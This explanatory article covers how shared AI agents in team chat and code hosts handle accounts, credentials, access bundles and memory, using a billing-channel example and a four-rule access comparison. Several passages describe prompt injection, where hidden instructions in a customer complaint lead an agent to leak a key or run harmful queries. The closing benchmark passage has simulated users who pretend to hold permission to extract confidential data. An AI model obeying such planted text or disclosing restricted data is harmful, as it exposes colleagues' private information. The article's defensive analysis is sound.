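# AI agents in workplace group chat: permissions, oversight and self-hosting

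## How AI agents joined team chat and code hosting

An AI agent is a program that uses tools to carry out tasks and is built on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. If someone asks why a web shop has become slow, an agent can look up the shop's response times, find the change that caused the slowdown and draft a fix, whereas a chatbot lists the usual causes. Until recently, most people worked with agents alone. In 2026, several software companies put agents into the group chats where teams talk and connected them to the sites where teams keep their code. Several colleagues can now instruct the same agent, and all of them can read its replies. Vendors call this "multiplayer", though "shared agent" is a plainer name.

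When several people share an agent, it is unclear whose wishes it should follow, whose files it may open, who may stop it, and how anyone could later find out what it did. There is little doubt about the first two with a private assistant, because it has only one user.

### The parts of the arrangement

For example, a small company that sells software by subscription might have a chat channel for billing problems. A channel is a chat room in a team messaging tool such as Slack or Microsoft Teams, open either to the company's whole workspace or only to the channel's members. In this example, four people use the billing channel. Alice leads finance and works with figures that the others are not allowed to see. Ben and Chen are engineers who maintain the program that sends invoices. Dana is an outside contractor redesigning the invoice page. The company has just added an AI agent.

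An AI agent has two main parts, a language model and a harness. The model only takes in text and produces more text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. If the model outputs a request to open a file, for example, the harness opens it and gives the model the contents. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. How much a model can do depends heavily on its harness.

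Ben and Chen keep the invoicing program in a repository, which stores a project's files and every earlier version of them. The repository is on a code host such as GitHub or GitLab. When Ben wants to change the program, he opens a pull request (a "merge request" on GitLab), and Chen reviews the proposed change before anyone merges it into the program. Tracked changes in a shared document work similarly.

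To reach any of this, the agent needs a credential, which is a password, token or key that lets anyone who holds it into a system. Many services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard for letting a program into someone's account without giving it the password. If Alice clicks "Allow" so that a scheduling app can read her calendar, the app receives an OAuth token. The token's scopes list what it permits, such as reading appointments but not deleting them. Slack advises customers to check an app's scopes before installing it, because they determine what the app can do and what data it can see.

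A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. One example is the account a nightly backup program logs in with, which keeps working after the employee who set it up has left. Vendors disagree about whether a shared agent should use a service account or the account of the person making the request.

### From notification bots to shared agents

Programs were posting in team chat long before language models arrived. A notification bot posts a message in the channel when something happens elsewhere, such as a test failing or a customer filing a complaint. Slash commands let people send instructions back. In Slack, for example, typing "/invite" and a name adds that person or app to the channel. These bots and commands need permissions too, but their behaviour is fixed in advance, so an administrator can list everything they will do.

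In September 2025, GitHub introduced a Teams app that starts a coding agent when someone mentions it in a thread, and renamed the older app "GitHub Notifications" (*Work with Copilot coding agent in Microsoft Teams*, 2025). The Slack version followed in October (*Work with Copilot coding agent in Slack*, 2025). There, a user could type a request, such as fixing missing tooltips, and follow the agent's progress in the thread. The upgrade needed new permissions, but customers who did not want to grant them could keep the old functions.

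Most agent work at that time was still private. A developer used Claude Code or Codex in a terminal (a text-only window for typing commands), and colleagues saw the result when it was finished. Even when someone made a request in public, the agent often depended on that person's own setup. PYMNTS's *Work Management Platform Slack Adds Claude Code* describes an early preview in which anyone could tag Claude in a channel, and Claude then picked a repository from those that the person who tagged it had already connected.

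Code hosts also let developers delegate work to agents. On GitHub, a developer can assign an issue (a written bug report or task) to the company's agent, Copilot, just as they would to a colleague, and Copilot opens a pull request in response. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, the agent receives the issue's title, description and existing comments when the issue is assigned, but does not receive comments added to the issue later. Any later changes to the request have to go on the pull request. GitLab made its equivalent, the Duo Agent Platform, generally available on 15 January 2026. The platform lets developers work with agents from issues and merge requests, includes a ready-made routine that turns a well-defined issue into a merge request, and can bring in Claude Code or Codex as outside agents (GitLab, 2026).

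Microsoft came close to a shared agent early on with its channel agent for Teams, announced in September 2025. The agent belongs to a single channel and appears in its member list. It answers questions about the conversation there and writes status reports, and every member sees the replies. Only people with a paid Copilot licence can question it, though the whole channel can see when it refuses an unlicensed colleague. Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (2026) found a bigger limitation. The agent stopped answering altogether if the channel had a guest or an outside member. At first it mostly read and summarised. A Microsoft notice, reproduced in itelio's *Channel agent orchestration with GitHub, Asana, and Jira via Model Context Protocol*, described a preview feature connecting it to GitHub and to the task trackers Asana and Jira, with a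 rollout from November 2025 to July 2026.

### The launches of 2026

Anthropic, which makes Claude, released Claude Tag for Slack on 23 June. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) explains that each channel has one Claude that works with everybody, and anyone can pick up the conversation where the last person left off. Administrators choose the tools, data and repositories Claude can use in each channel, and it builds a memory of the channel's work. If administrators switch on a setting called "ambient", Claude also posts unprompted, for example about an unresolved thread that has gone quiet. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout* (2026) described the launch as part of Anthropic's push for business customers. Anthropic still labels the product a public beta.

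Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, followed on 21 July with Buzz. Block's *Introducing Buzz* (2026) presents a free, open-source workspace with channels, direct messages and code repositories, where agents post, review code and run approved automations alongside people. Each agent has its own cryptographic identity, and a company can run the whole workspace on its own machines. Euronews' *Forget Slack and Teams* (2026) called Buzz a rival to Slack and GitHub. The comparison with GitHub was generous, since Block itself described the code hosting as early.

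On 20 August Slack announced Slack Code, which adds "code channels", temporary rooms that each hold one piece of work. An agent opens the room from an existing conversation and carries the context over. It can post line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, working previews of a page and longer documents there for people to inspect (Slack, 2026). When the work is done, the agent closes the session. Agents from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub, OpenAI and Vercel worked with Slack Code at launch. *Agentic coding is now multiplayer*, published by Slack's owner Salesforce, describes a product manager who sees a bug report and asks an agent for a fix, then brings in an engineer to check the code and tell the agent to go ahead.

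Nuñez (2026), in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, describes a demonstration before the launch in which Jeff Wang of Cognition showed the company's agent, Devin, responding to a complaint about a broken feature. Devin marked the message with an emoji, investigated, opened a pull request and tagged the engineer responsible for that code. It tested the feature in a web browser on its own computer. Partway through, a designer posted a design file in the channel, and Devin incorporated it.

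GitHub brought the shared form of Copilot to Slack and Teams in August. In Slack, anyone can join the code channel from the original thread and redirect or stop the session, but GitHub's existing permissions still limit what Copilot can do (GitHub, 2026). In Teams, everyone in the conversation can ask questions and steer Copilot, and people with write access to the repository can have it make changes (GitHub, 2026).

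The latest of these launches came on 7 December from Cursor, a coding tool now called Grok Build. Mentioning "@Build" in Slack, Teams, GitHub or the task trackers Linear and Jira starts a cloud agent, which runs on a remote machine. Cursor's *Multiplayer Agents Everywhere you Work* says that teammates can steer the agent while it runs if they have their own access to the repository. Microsoft's new Copilot Workspaces also let several people use and edit one long-running agent workflow, according to Bob O'Donnell's TechSpot column *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026). In its December update on Teams, Microsoft (2026) writes of bringing agents into chats, channels and meetings as "digital teammates".

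It is hard to say how widely teams use these agents, because the available figures come from companies selling related products. Anthropic says its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of its product team's code, but that figure covers one team at the company that makes the product, using a version that customers do not have. Cognition's Wang told reporters that the number of pull requests his company merges had risen tenfold in a few months while headcount grew by about 40%, a roughly sevenfold rise per employee. That count does not measure how large or useful the changes were. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for managing them. Registered agents are not necessarily in use, and the total does not separate shared agents in channels from all the others. O'Donnell noted stories of companies that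 had not seen the return they expected from agents, and thought that moving from individual to group use had been harder than the individual successes suggested.

### What changed when the agent became shared

Unlike the older bots and private assistants, each of these agents takes instructions from many people, keeps working after they log off, and acts in other systems as well as talking.

When several people can instruct an agent, the person whose message started the task (the requester) may not be the one who shapes the result. Suppose Ben asks the agent to change how the invoicing program rounds tax. Chen replies in the thread that it should leave last year's invoices alone, and Alice, who cannot read code but knows the tax rules, adds that Ben has the rounding backwards. Claude Tag reads every reply in a thread it has joined, so it sees both replies without anyone mentioning it again.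 Vendors present this mix of people as an advantage, with some justification. Wang says that many of Cognition's bug reports come from its sales team, and previously a salesperson would have had to find an engineer with time to spare. But a chat thread shows messages from Ben, Chen and Alice in the same way, even though they have different jobs and different rights over the program.

Whether Dana can use the agent depends on the kind of account the company gives her. Slack does not allow guests to use agents, and its developer guide, *Agent design*, repeats this rule. If Dana has a full member's account, Claude Tag lets her instruct the agent just as Alice can by default, unless the company restricts who may use it. In Teams, as the channel agent worked in January, the agent would not have responded to any of the four if Dana were a guest. Slack's rule prevents guests from addressing the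 agent, but the agent may still read Dana's messages in a thread when Ben calls on it. This creates a risk of prompt injection, where an agent wrongly treats text it has read as an instruction.

The agent also keeps working when nobody is watching. Claude Tag runs in a sandbox, a temporary, isolated computer in the cloud, and continues after the requester closes Slack. It can schedule tasks for itself and work on a project over hours or days. GitHub advertises that Copilot continues while its user is in a meeting or commuting. This is much of the appeal, and it leads people to start more work than they can follow. Wang expects "everybody working on like dozens of agents at a time". Ben might start the agent on the tax change at five o'clock and go home. If Alice notices at seven that the agent has misunderstood, she has to know that she can stop it. Claude Tag threads have a Stop button,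 but it only helps if someone is looking at the thread.

The agent also works outside the chat. In a sample conversation in Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*, one employee complains that the checkout page is slow and another asks Claude to investigate. Claude pulls response times from Datadog, a monitoring service, compares the morning's new release with the previous code, reproduces the slow database query and starts on a pull request. Only the checklist and the replies appear in Slack. The rest happens in systems that each have their own accounts and access rules. Claude Tag starts with no access of its own to any of them, so an administrator has to connect each one, or a member has to let Claude use a personal connection for that member's own requests. In the billing channel, the agent would need credentials for the code host, perhaps for the monitoring service,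 and possibly for the accounting system, which Alice can open but Ben, Chen and Dana cannot.

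## Whose account the agent acts under

Before the agent in the billing channel can open any of these systems, the company has to decide whose account the agent will use. When engineers at Block built their company's first agent for Slack, they ran a quick internal poll on whose credentials a shared agent should use. Block's *Buzz!* reports that everyone suggested someone else's.

Companies now let an agent use the account of the person making the request, give it service accounts that an administrator sets up, or give it its own cryptographic key.

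### Borrowing the requester's account

If Alice sends Claude Tag a direct message, it uses the connections on her own Claude account. It can reach only what her accounts can reach, and most of what it does appears under her name. Anthropic notes that pull requests are an exception because the Claude GitHub App is always their author, but Claude can still work only with repositories that Alice has connected.

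The best argument for letting an agent borrow a person's account is that the permissions already exist. If a company allows Alice but not Ben to open the accounting system, the system enforces that decision whether Alice or her agent is using it. Borrowing also means a person is answerable for each action. Auth0, which sells login and identity software, argues that a service account "erases authorship", because every change appears under the bot's name and the log doesn't show who authorised it. Some organisations also require a human author for code changes and may block a bot's pull requests.

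Having an agent act under one person's account gets awkward when colleagues share the agent. In *Buzz made me rethink how teams use agents*, Ross describes a colleague's agent at the software group Soapbox that filed bug reports for the whole team under her name. He used it for a while but never got comfortable submitting reports as somebody else, so he built his own. Ross now favours borrowed accounts for personal agents and separate identities for shared ones. Soapbox makes an app for Buzz, so he has some stake in recommending separate identities for shared agents.

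### Service accounts set up by an administrator

In channels, Claude Tag uses its own accounts, an arrangement that Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) calls agent identity. It posts to Slack as the Claude app, opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App, and accesses the company's data warehouse (a database for reports and analysis) through a service account. Its access depends on the channel's access bundle, the set of tools, repositories and credentials that an administrator attaches to the channel.

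When Claude acts under its own identity, everyone in the channel gets the same capabilities, so an administrator can work out what the agent might do without knowing who will ask. If something goes wrong, revoking that identity ends Claude's access everywhere it used it, and nobody has to search through dozens of employees' accounts for things an agent did. The drawback is that someone who cannot open a repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings give Claude access. Anthropic concedes that this is unusual but considers it necessary for agents that work autonomously with a whole team.

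### A key of the agent's own

Buzz gives each agent a keypair, which is two linked numbers. The agent signs its messages with the private one, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. Buzz runs on Nostr, an open protocol for signed messages, where the public key serves as the account name and no company issues it. An agent's owner signs an authorisation for it, and the agent signs its own work, so the record shows both who acted and who allowed it. A team can change the model or the harness without losing the agent's identity, and anyone could still check the signatures if Buzz closed down.

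Block's *Buzz*, the project's front page, describes agents as "Scoped by identity, not by permission flags". In practice, a company limits an agent as it would a new colleague, by choosing which channels it joins. Block's *Security Policy*, in a copy from May when the project was still named Sprout, makes channel membership the only access control. Members can read and write, and the server rejects everyone else. This is easy to understand but coarse, since an agent that only needs to read the billing channel can also post there.

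The key also works only with systems that support Nostr. An accounting system that doesn't will require an ordinary password or token, so the team must again decide whose the agent should use.

### Anthropic's case against borrowing

Anthropic gives two reasons why a shared agent should not act as its user. The first is that agents have become more autonomous and now keep working long after the requester has logged off. Anthropic estimates that the length of task an agent can reliably complete alone doubles about every four months.

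An agent can still borrow a person's permissions when that person is absent. OAuth already lets programs do this, which is how a scheduling app can move Alice's meetings while she sleeps. Block's *Who's Asking?* describes a more careful system that the company built for its internal agents. When an engineer gives an agent a task, the agent's software receives a short-lived token that identifies the engineer. If the work will outlast the session, the software exchanges this for a delegated token, which identifies both the engineer and the program acting for them. For each later request, a central service allows the agent to do only what the engineer is permitted to do at that moment and has agreed to delegate.

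For example, Ben might have permission to read logs, edit the invoicing program and release new versions of it. If he has agreed to let the agent only read logs and draft edits, it cannot release anything. If he loses his permission to edit, the agent loses it too, even halfway through a task. Block is still extending the system to more of its software, but the system shows that an agent can keep working for someone who has gone home without taking over their whole account or leaving them out of the record.

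Autonomy is a better argument against using an employee's account when nobody has asked the agent to act. If Claude decides on its own to follow up an unresolved thread, any choice of employee to act as would be arbitrary. Cursor's product relies heavily on users' own permissions elsewhere, but it runs automations on credentials that belong to the team.

Anthropic's second reason is that several people may steer the agent at once, and no single person's permissions would be right all the time. Cursor's shared agents handle this by using the authorisation of whoever is steering at the moment, even if that changes partway through a task. The agent sends approval prompts privately to that person, opens pull requests under their name and bills them for the usage. The agent itself runs under a service account that belongs to the team, so nobody's private files or passwords load onto its machine.

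This works well when Ben and Chen want separate things, but less well for the change to tax rounding, which Ben, Chen and Alice all shaped. The pull request contains all three contributions but carries only one name. Alice might not have been able to contribute at all, because Cursor lets people steer the agent only if they have their own access to the repository. A finance lead with no account on the code host would have to ask an engineer to pass on her correction, and shared agents were supposed to remove that kind of relay.

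So the second reason is stronger than the first. Cursor's example shows that a company can always choose someone's permissions for the agent to use, but that choice means less as more people contribute to the same piece of work.

Anthropic now lets Claude borrow a user's personal connections for some tasks in channels. If Alice asks for a figure that only her own accounting connection can reach, Claude asks for her consent and then uses her connection for that part of the task. The accounting system records the work under her name. If Ben asks for something in the same thread, Claude uses the channel's ordinary access. This is useful, but it weakens Anthropic's promise in June that, with no personal credentials involved, a shared channel could "never become a side door into someone's private documents". Once Alice has lent her connection, her documents are safe only if she understood what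 she was agreeing to and Claude posts nothing it shouldn't. Claude holds some results for the user to review before posting them, which reduces the risk of sharing something private.

### One request through Claude Tag

Suppose Ben asks Claude in the billing channel to chart last week's failed payments, which are in the data warehouse. His message starts a session in a thread beneath it. Claude gets a sandbox for that thread and can read files, write code and run it there. The sandbox contains none of the credentials the administrator has set up.

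When Claude queries the warehouse, the query first passes through Agent Proxy, which sits between the sandbox and the rest of the network. Agent Proxy blocks the request unless a connection or web address allowed by the administrator, or the sandbox's general network setting, permits the destination. If it blocks a request, Claude names the address in the thread so that an administrator can add it. Agent Proxy carries only web traffic, so Claude cannot reach a database that requires its own connection protocol, even if the administrator has allowed its address. Requests to GitHub go through a separate proxy with its own rules.

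If the warehouse is on the list, Agent Proxy fetches the matching credential from a separate store, attaches it to the query and forwards the query. The warehouse receives a request from the service account, checks what that account may read and returns the payment data. Claude draws the chart and posts it in the thread as the Claude app. The warehouse's own log records the query under the service account.

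The model never receives the key. A model can repeat anything in the text it has been given, so if the key were there, a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's complaint might get Claude to post it in the channel, or Claude might print it by accident while debugging. Keeping the key in the proxy prevents these leaks, but it does not prevent harmful use of the access the key provides. Someone who tricks Claude into running a harmful query does not need to steal the key, because the proxy will attach it to any request the administrator's rules allow.

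Buzz's instructions are simpler and offer less protection here. The person running an agent puts the agent's private key in a setting on the machine where the agent runs, so that the command-line tool can find it. An agent that can run commands there may well be able to read the key.

### What identity specialists object to

The warehouse received the query without Ben's name. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* makes this one of its main complaints about Claude Tag, because the systems receiving the agent's requests cannot take into account who asked. The article accepts both of Anthropic's reasons and agrees that the agent needs an identity separate from any user's. Curity sells access-control software, and the article ends by recommending Curity's own product as the remedy.

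For some connections, Claude presents a signed identity token instead of a stored key. According to Anthropic's *Identity token reference*, the token identifies the organisation, the agent and usually the Slack channel, but contains nothing about the person making the request. A data warehouse therefore cannot use it to answer Alice and refuse Dana when both ask through the same channel. Anthropic said in June that it planned to check the requester's permissions too, so that Claude would act only if both the channel and the person had permission. That would make Claude Tag similar to Block's internal system.

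Curity also objects to standing privilege, meaning access that remains available when the agent has nothing to do. It prefers a separate credential for each task that expires afterwards. Claude's identity tokens partly address this objection because they last only ten minutes. But Claude can get a new token whenever it makes another request, so its access continues after each token expires. Anthropic's June plans included one-time grants for single sensitive actions, which would address more of the objection.

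A third objection, from Curity, was that Claude Tag's controls did not connect to a customer's own authorisation server or gateway (the checkpoint a company places in front of its internal services). Anthropic now documents how to connect both.

### When the requester leaves the company

Suppose Ben asks the agent to check every Monday for invoices that failed to send, and then he resigns. If the agent was using his account, the company may stop the Monday check when it closes the account. The speech-recognition company Deepgram warns customers about this problem in *Safely Removing Team Members With Active API Keys*. When a customer removes someone from a project, Deepgram automatically disables the keys that person created, and any live service that relies on those keys goes down.

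The opposite problem is that an agent can keep its access after the employee leaves. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes a single command for cancelling all of one user's tokens. The server that receives it must cancel refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens, but the draft only recommends cancelling access tokens already in use. An agent might therefore keep acting as Ben after his last day, until its current access token expires.

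With a service account, the check still runs the next Monday. This is the strongest practical argument for service accounts. But closing Ben's accounts leaves the agent's credentials active, so someone has to remember which jobs he set up and decide whether anyone still wants them.

In Buzz, the outcome depends on who owns the agent. Once the company removes an owner, that owner's agents cannot reconnect, and the company can also end their active sessions if it needs to cut them off immediately. This works well for Ben's personal agents. But if he also owned the agent that the whole billing channel used, his colleagues lose it the same day unless somebody has arranged for a new owner. Ben may also still have a copy of that agent's private key, since he set it up.

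### When someone steals the agent's key

Claude's identity tokens expire after ten minutes, and each works only at the destination it was made for. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, perhaps one copied from a log file, but Anthropic provides no way to revoke it before it expires. An ordinary stored key has no such time limit. If one is stolen, the company has to cancel it at the service that issued it, because deleting it from Claude's settings would stop Claude from using it but leave the thief's copy working.

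The private key of a Buzz agent does not expire, and no issuer can cancel it. When a program connects, the server sends it a random challenge, and the program proves that it has the key by signing the challenge. Anyone who steals a copy of the key can do the same. The company can shut the thief out by removing the key from the server's list of members and ending any open sessions. The thief can still produce valid signatures, but that server will reject them. The owner's key is unaffected, which is an advantage over letting the agent use the owner's key.

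Removing the key from one server does nothing on another, because each Buzz community keeps its own state. According to Block's April description of the architecture, under the Sprout name, servers do not replicate or exchange messages. noze, which sells a related product, found the same in *Buzz* after the July launch. Under Nostr's *NIP-43*, a draft extension to the protocol, each server publishes and signs its own membership list. If the company had also added its agent to a supplier's Buzz server, the thief could keep using the key there until the supplier removed it too.

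At the launch, Block promoted the portability of these identities as a benefit, writing that an agent's identity, history and reputation would travel with it to any system compatible with Nostr. A thief who steals an identity can also use it on any of those systems. Reputation shared between servers might have warned the supplier, but Block lists it among the ideas for which it has not yet written any code.

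The thief has even more freedom outside Buzz. Soapbox's *Guide to Open Source Nostr Security* explains that ordinary Nostr servers accept any message with a valid signature, whoever signed it. The owner's authorisation can limit dates and types of message, but *nipOA* (2026), an independent software library for checking these authorisations, quotes a rule that servers need not verify them, so the limits protect only people whose software does. In a forum discussion of leaked Nostr keys, CrewClaw pointed out that an owner can publish a signed statement that a key is compromised, "but nothing enforces it". A company could contain the damage by giving its agent a different key on each server, but the agent would then lose the portable identity that Block advertises.

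## What the agent may reach when people in the channel have different access

An agent that answers questions in a chat channel under a chief financial officer's permissions may post salary data that most people in the channel aren't allowed to see. South (2025) gives this example in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for logging in. South argues that agents have no standard way to work out which permissions all the members of a channel share.

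An agent in a shared channel can reveal restricted information in two ways. Dana might ask it to summarise a contract she isn't allowed to open, and get the summary. Or Alice, who is allowed to read the contract, might ask about it, and Dana might see the reply. Checking the permissions of whoever asks would block Dana's request, but she could still see the reply to Alice.

### Four rules for the same ten documents

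Suppose the company has ten billing documents. Alice may read all of them, Ben may read 1 to 7, Chen 1 to 5, and Dana only 1 and 2. An administrator has put documents 1 to 6 in the channel's access bundle. P(u) is the set of documents that person u may read, B is the set of documents in the bundle, and the symbol ∩ between two sets means the documents they have in common.

The company could let the agent use whatever the requester can read, P(requester). Agents that borrow a user's account work this way, as does Slack's Real-Time Search, which lets AI apps find only the messages and files that the person searching can see. The company could instead let the agent use the whole bundle, B, whoever asks, as Claude Tag does in channels. It could also limit the agent to documents in the bundle that the requester can read, B ∩ P(requester), or to those that every channel member can read, B ∩ P(m)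 taken over all members m.

| What the agent may use | Documents available when Alice asks | Of those, closed to Dana | Documents available when Dana asks | Of those, closed to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester's access: P(requester) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Bundle: B | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Bundle and requester: B ∩ P(requester) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Bundle and every member: B ∩ P(m) for all m | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

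These are the documents the agent may draw on, and any one reply will probably reveal less. Adding a check on the requester to the bundle solves the problem of Dana's own questions, because the agent can then use only two documents to answer her instead of six. The check makes no difference when Alice asks, so Dana can still read answers based on four documents that are closed to her.

Borrowing the requester's account protects readers least when the requester is senior, as in South's example. The bundle limits what Alice can accidentally show everyone. Only the rule that checks every member's access protects Dana's colleagues from both kinds of mistake, but it leaves Alice with two of the six documents in the bundle.

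### What the strictest rule costs

In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft argue for a strict rule that an assistant should use only material that everyone who will see its output may read. Their main example is email. If Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to two other people, it should use only what all three may read. In a shared document, the rule covers everyone who can open it. The equivalent group in a chat channel is its whole membership.

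Whichever of the four rules a company picks, there is good reason to check access before the model receives any text. A filter on the finished reply would have to recognise confidential information after the model had reworded it, and such filters usually have no record of what each recipient may read.

The strict rule can keep the agent from using documents that almost everyone in the channel can open, though. If Dana, the contractor, left the billing channel, the agent could use documents 1 to 5 again, three more than it can use now. The loss can be greater when people's access overlaps less. In this example, for any two people, one can open everything the other can. If Alice could open only finance files and Ben only code, they would have no files in common, and the agent could use nothing.

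Bhatt and colleagues faced the same trade-off with Copilot Tuning, a Microsoft product that trains a model further on a company's own documents. Under their principle, a person may use the trained model only if they may read every document used in that training, so more documents mean fewer users. One of their solutions is to choose the combination of people and documents that gives the most person-document pairs. With the billing documents, including all four people gives 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. Leaving out Dana gives 3 × 5 = 15, Alice and Ben alone give 2 × 7 = 14, and Alice alone gives 10. The best choice by this measure is to train on documents 1 to 5 and not give Dana the model. Finding the best combination is very slow for a large company, so they propose a shortcut that starts from the company's existing access lists.

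That works for a model that a company trains occasionally, but nobody can remove Dana from a channel each time Alice has a question. The agent could instead answer Alice in a private message. She would then be the only reader, so the same strict rule would allow all six documents in the bundle. Bhatt and colleagues also allow an exception for consent. If a person reviews the draft before it goes out, the assistant can ask her whether to include something the recipient may not read, but it has to leave the material out when it sends messages by itself. Consent only works if Alice knows what Dana is allowed to see, and in a channel of eighty people she probably won't.

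Even the strict rule applies only to the people in the channel when the agent replies. Someone who joins next month can scroll back and read the answer. Companies already accept this for messages people write, but an agent can put much more information into a channel than its members would have copied there.

### Who sets the limits in practice

Claude Tag uses the bundle rule in channels, so its safety depends on what is in the bundle and who can get into the channel. Different people often control the bundle and access to the channel.

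Administrators can attach tools and repositories to all of Slack, to one workspace, or to one channel, and each channel inherits the settings of the levels above it. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Tag* warns that credentials and repositories combine differently. If several levels have a credential for the same service, Claude uses only the one from the narrowest level. Repository access accumulates across levels, so an administrator who grants "all repos" for the whole organisation grants them in the billing channel too, even if that channel's own bundle lists a single repository. Determining what B contains therefore requires checking the combined result for the channel.

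Anthropic warns that for a public channel, the "join policy becomes the effective access control for whatever the bundle grants". In most Slack workspaces, anyone can join a public channel. If the billing channel is public and its bundle includes the data warehouse, an employee without a warehouse account can join and ask Claude to query the warehouse. Anthropic recommends keeping powerful credentials in private channels, where new members need an invitation. Anyone who sends an invitation is then also granting use of those credentials through Claude, and may not realise it.

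Tenable, a security company and Anthropic partner, published *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* in July 2026. Like Curity, it noted that Claude Tag ignores the requester's own permissions in channels, whereas Slack's own GitHub app uses each person's GitHub token and shows them only what they could already see.

Tenable also reported that for services such as Google Drive, the bundle reused the login of the administrator who had connected the service. This is South's problem again, with an administrator in place of the finance chief. If the administrator can open the salary folder, the bundle may include it. Pluto Security advises connecting a dedicated service account, never a person's own account.

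Tenable sent its findings to Anthropic on 30 June through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. Anthropic replied a little over two hours later, explaining the access model, and said on 2 July that it had passed Tenable's comments about the setup process to the product team. Tenable's article does not report a change to the access model, which is unsurprising because Anthropic had already publicly described the shared access as a deliberate choice. Tenable advises customers to review bundles and channel membership together, limit who can invite people to sensitive channels, and use personal access instead of a shared identity where the task allows it.

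The people making these decisions may not work in security. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, a company can appoint a channel manager, who must belong to the channel and can add repositories and credentials to its bundle. Ordinary members can invite Claude into a channel, according to Anthropic's guide for Slack administrators. Claude then has whatever access the channel inherits. An engineer might add Claude, a team lead might connect the accounting system, and a month later someone else might invite a contractor. Each step could look harmless to the person taking it.

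In a June article, Anthropic suggested that administrators could fit each channel's access to its "least-privileged member". In the billing channel, that means cutting the bundle to documents 1 and 2. This gives the same result as the strict rule until the members or their rights change. If Dana loses access to document 2, or somebody with even less access joins, an administrator has to notice and edit the bundle. Anthropic also says in the article that the teams that get the most out of Claude give it generous access from the start. A company cannot do both in a channel whose members have very different rights. It would do better to give Alice a separate private channel for finance work than to look for one bundle that suits both her and Dana.

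Anthropic's planned check on the requester's permissions would change the bundle rule to B ∩ P(requester). The check does not appear in Anthropic's documentation on restricting Claude Tag as of 4 December. According to that documentation, companies can decide who may use Claude, but anyone allowed to use it gets the channel's full access. If the check arrives in the form Anthropic described, Dana will no longer be able to get document 6 by asking Claude, but she will still be able to read about it in the channel when Alice asks.

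### Guests, other companies and search

By default, Claude Tag doesn't work in a channel that includes a Slack guest. Slack has a rule against guests using agents, but Anthropic documents a "Channel only" setting under which Claude answers them. With this setting, while a guest is present, Claude loses everything the channel would normally inherit from the workspace or the organisation, including tools, repositories, instructions and memory. If the first guest joins partway through a conversation, Claude restarts it with the reduced access when a member next writes.

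With "Channel only" switched on, Claude can still use anything an administrator has attached directly to the channel, and guests can ask it to. For example, if the billing channel has its own connection to the warehouse, a guest named Dana can have Claude query the warehouse. The setting protects the rest of the company's data from Dana, but not the billing channel's own.

The same applies when a company shares a channel with another company through Slack Connect, if an administrator has turned Claude on there. Tools attached directly to the channel remain available, even if someone attached them long before the channel was shared. An old internal channel could easily contain a connection that everybody has forgotten, and Anthropic tells administrators to check the channel's bundles and Claude's notes before sharing it.

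Claude's search comes close to the strict rule. By default it can search every public channel in the workspace, including those it hasn't joined, but it never searches private channels. It cannot search at all in a channel with a guest, because the guest might not be able to see the results in Slack. Full members can open every public channel, so when only full members are present, they could all have found the same messages, and Claude does not need to compare their permissions document by document. However, the search misses anything in private channels, even when everyone present belongs to them. Administrators can narrow the search to channels Claude is in, but they cannot switch it off.

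### What the agent remembers

An agent may also repeat something it read earlier. If Claude read a document on Monday and took notes, it can repeat information from those notes on Friday without reopening the document. A rule that only controls access to the document won't prevent this.

Claude Tag keeps separate notes for each private channel and one shared set for a workspace's public channels. According to Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*, Claude can also use the shared notes in a private channel, but what it learns there stays there. Claude should therefore not mention a legal dispute from the lawyers' private channel when an engineer asks a question elsewhere. Administrators can view, edit and delete the notes, so the lawyers should assume that people outside their channel can read them.

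Keeping notes by place is simple, but a place's members can change, and the same people can share more than one place. If Alice, Ben and Chen agree on a refund policy in one private channel, Claude cannot recall it in another private channel with the same members. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) criticizes designs that keep a separate memory for each user or session on similar grounds. If Dana later joins the first channel, Claude can tell her about the policy, though nobody decided that she should know.

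In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) proposes labelling each remembered fact with the people who were present when the agent learned it. The agent may use the fact only if everyone who will see its reply is on that list. If Alice and Ben told the agent about a price rise, the agent could mention it to Ben alone, but not in the billing channel with Chen and Dana. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only facts that are open to everyone.

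Liu tested the design in 79 invented scenarios, and no forbidden fact reached the text given to the model. As Liu says, the rule guarantees this result, so the test only checks that the software follows the rule. It doesn't show whether people would like working with such an agent, and they might find it oddly forgetful. If Ben and Chen each told the agent the same news separately, it still couldn't mention the news when both were present, because neither had been in the other's conversation. The software also can't check each fact in a summary that combines several conversations, so it withholds these summaries from everyone except the agent's owner.

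### Whether models can judge for themselves

A company might hope to skip these rules and just tell the model who may know what. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 26 models follow such instructions. In one part of the test, called Muses-Bench, a model guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Simulated users then ask for the information over several rounds. Some have permission, while others pretend to have it or try to persuade the model to share the information anyway. This part has 216 scenarios with two to ten users each, according to *Org-Agent* (2026).

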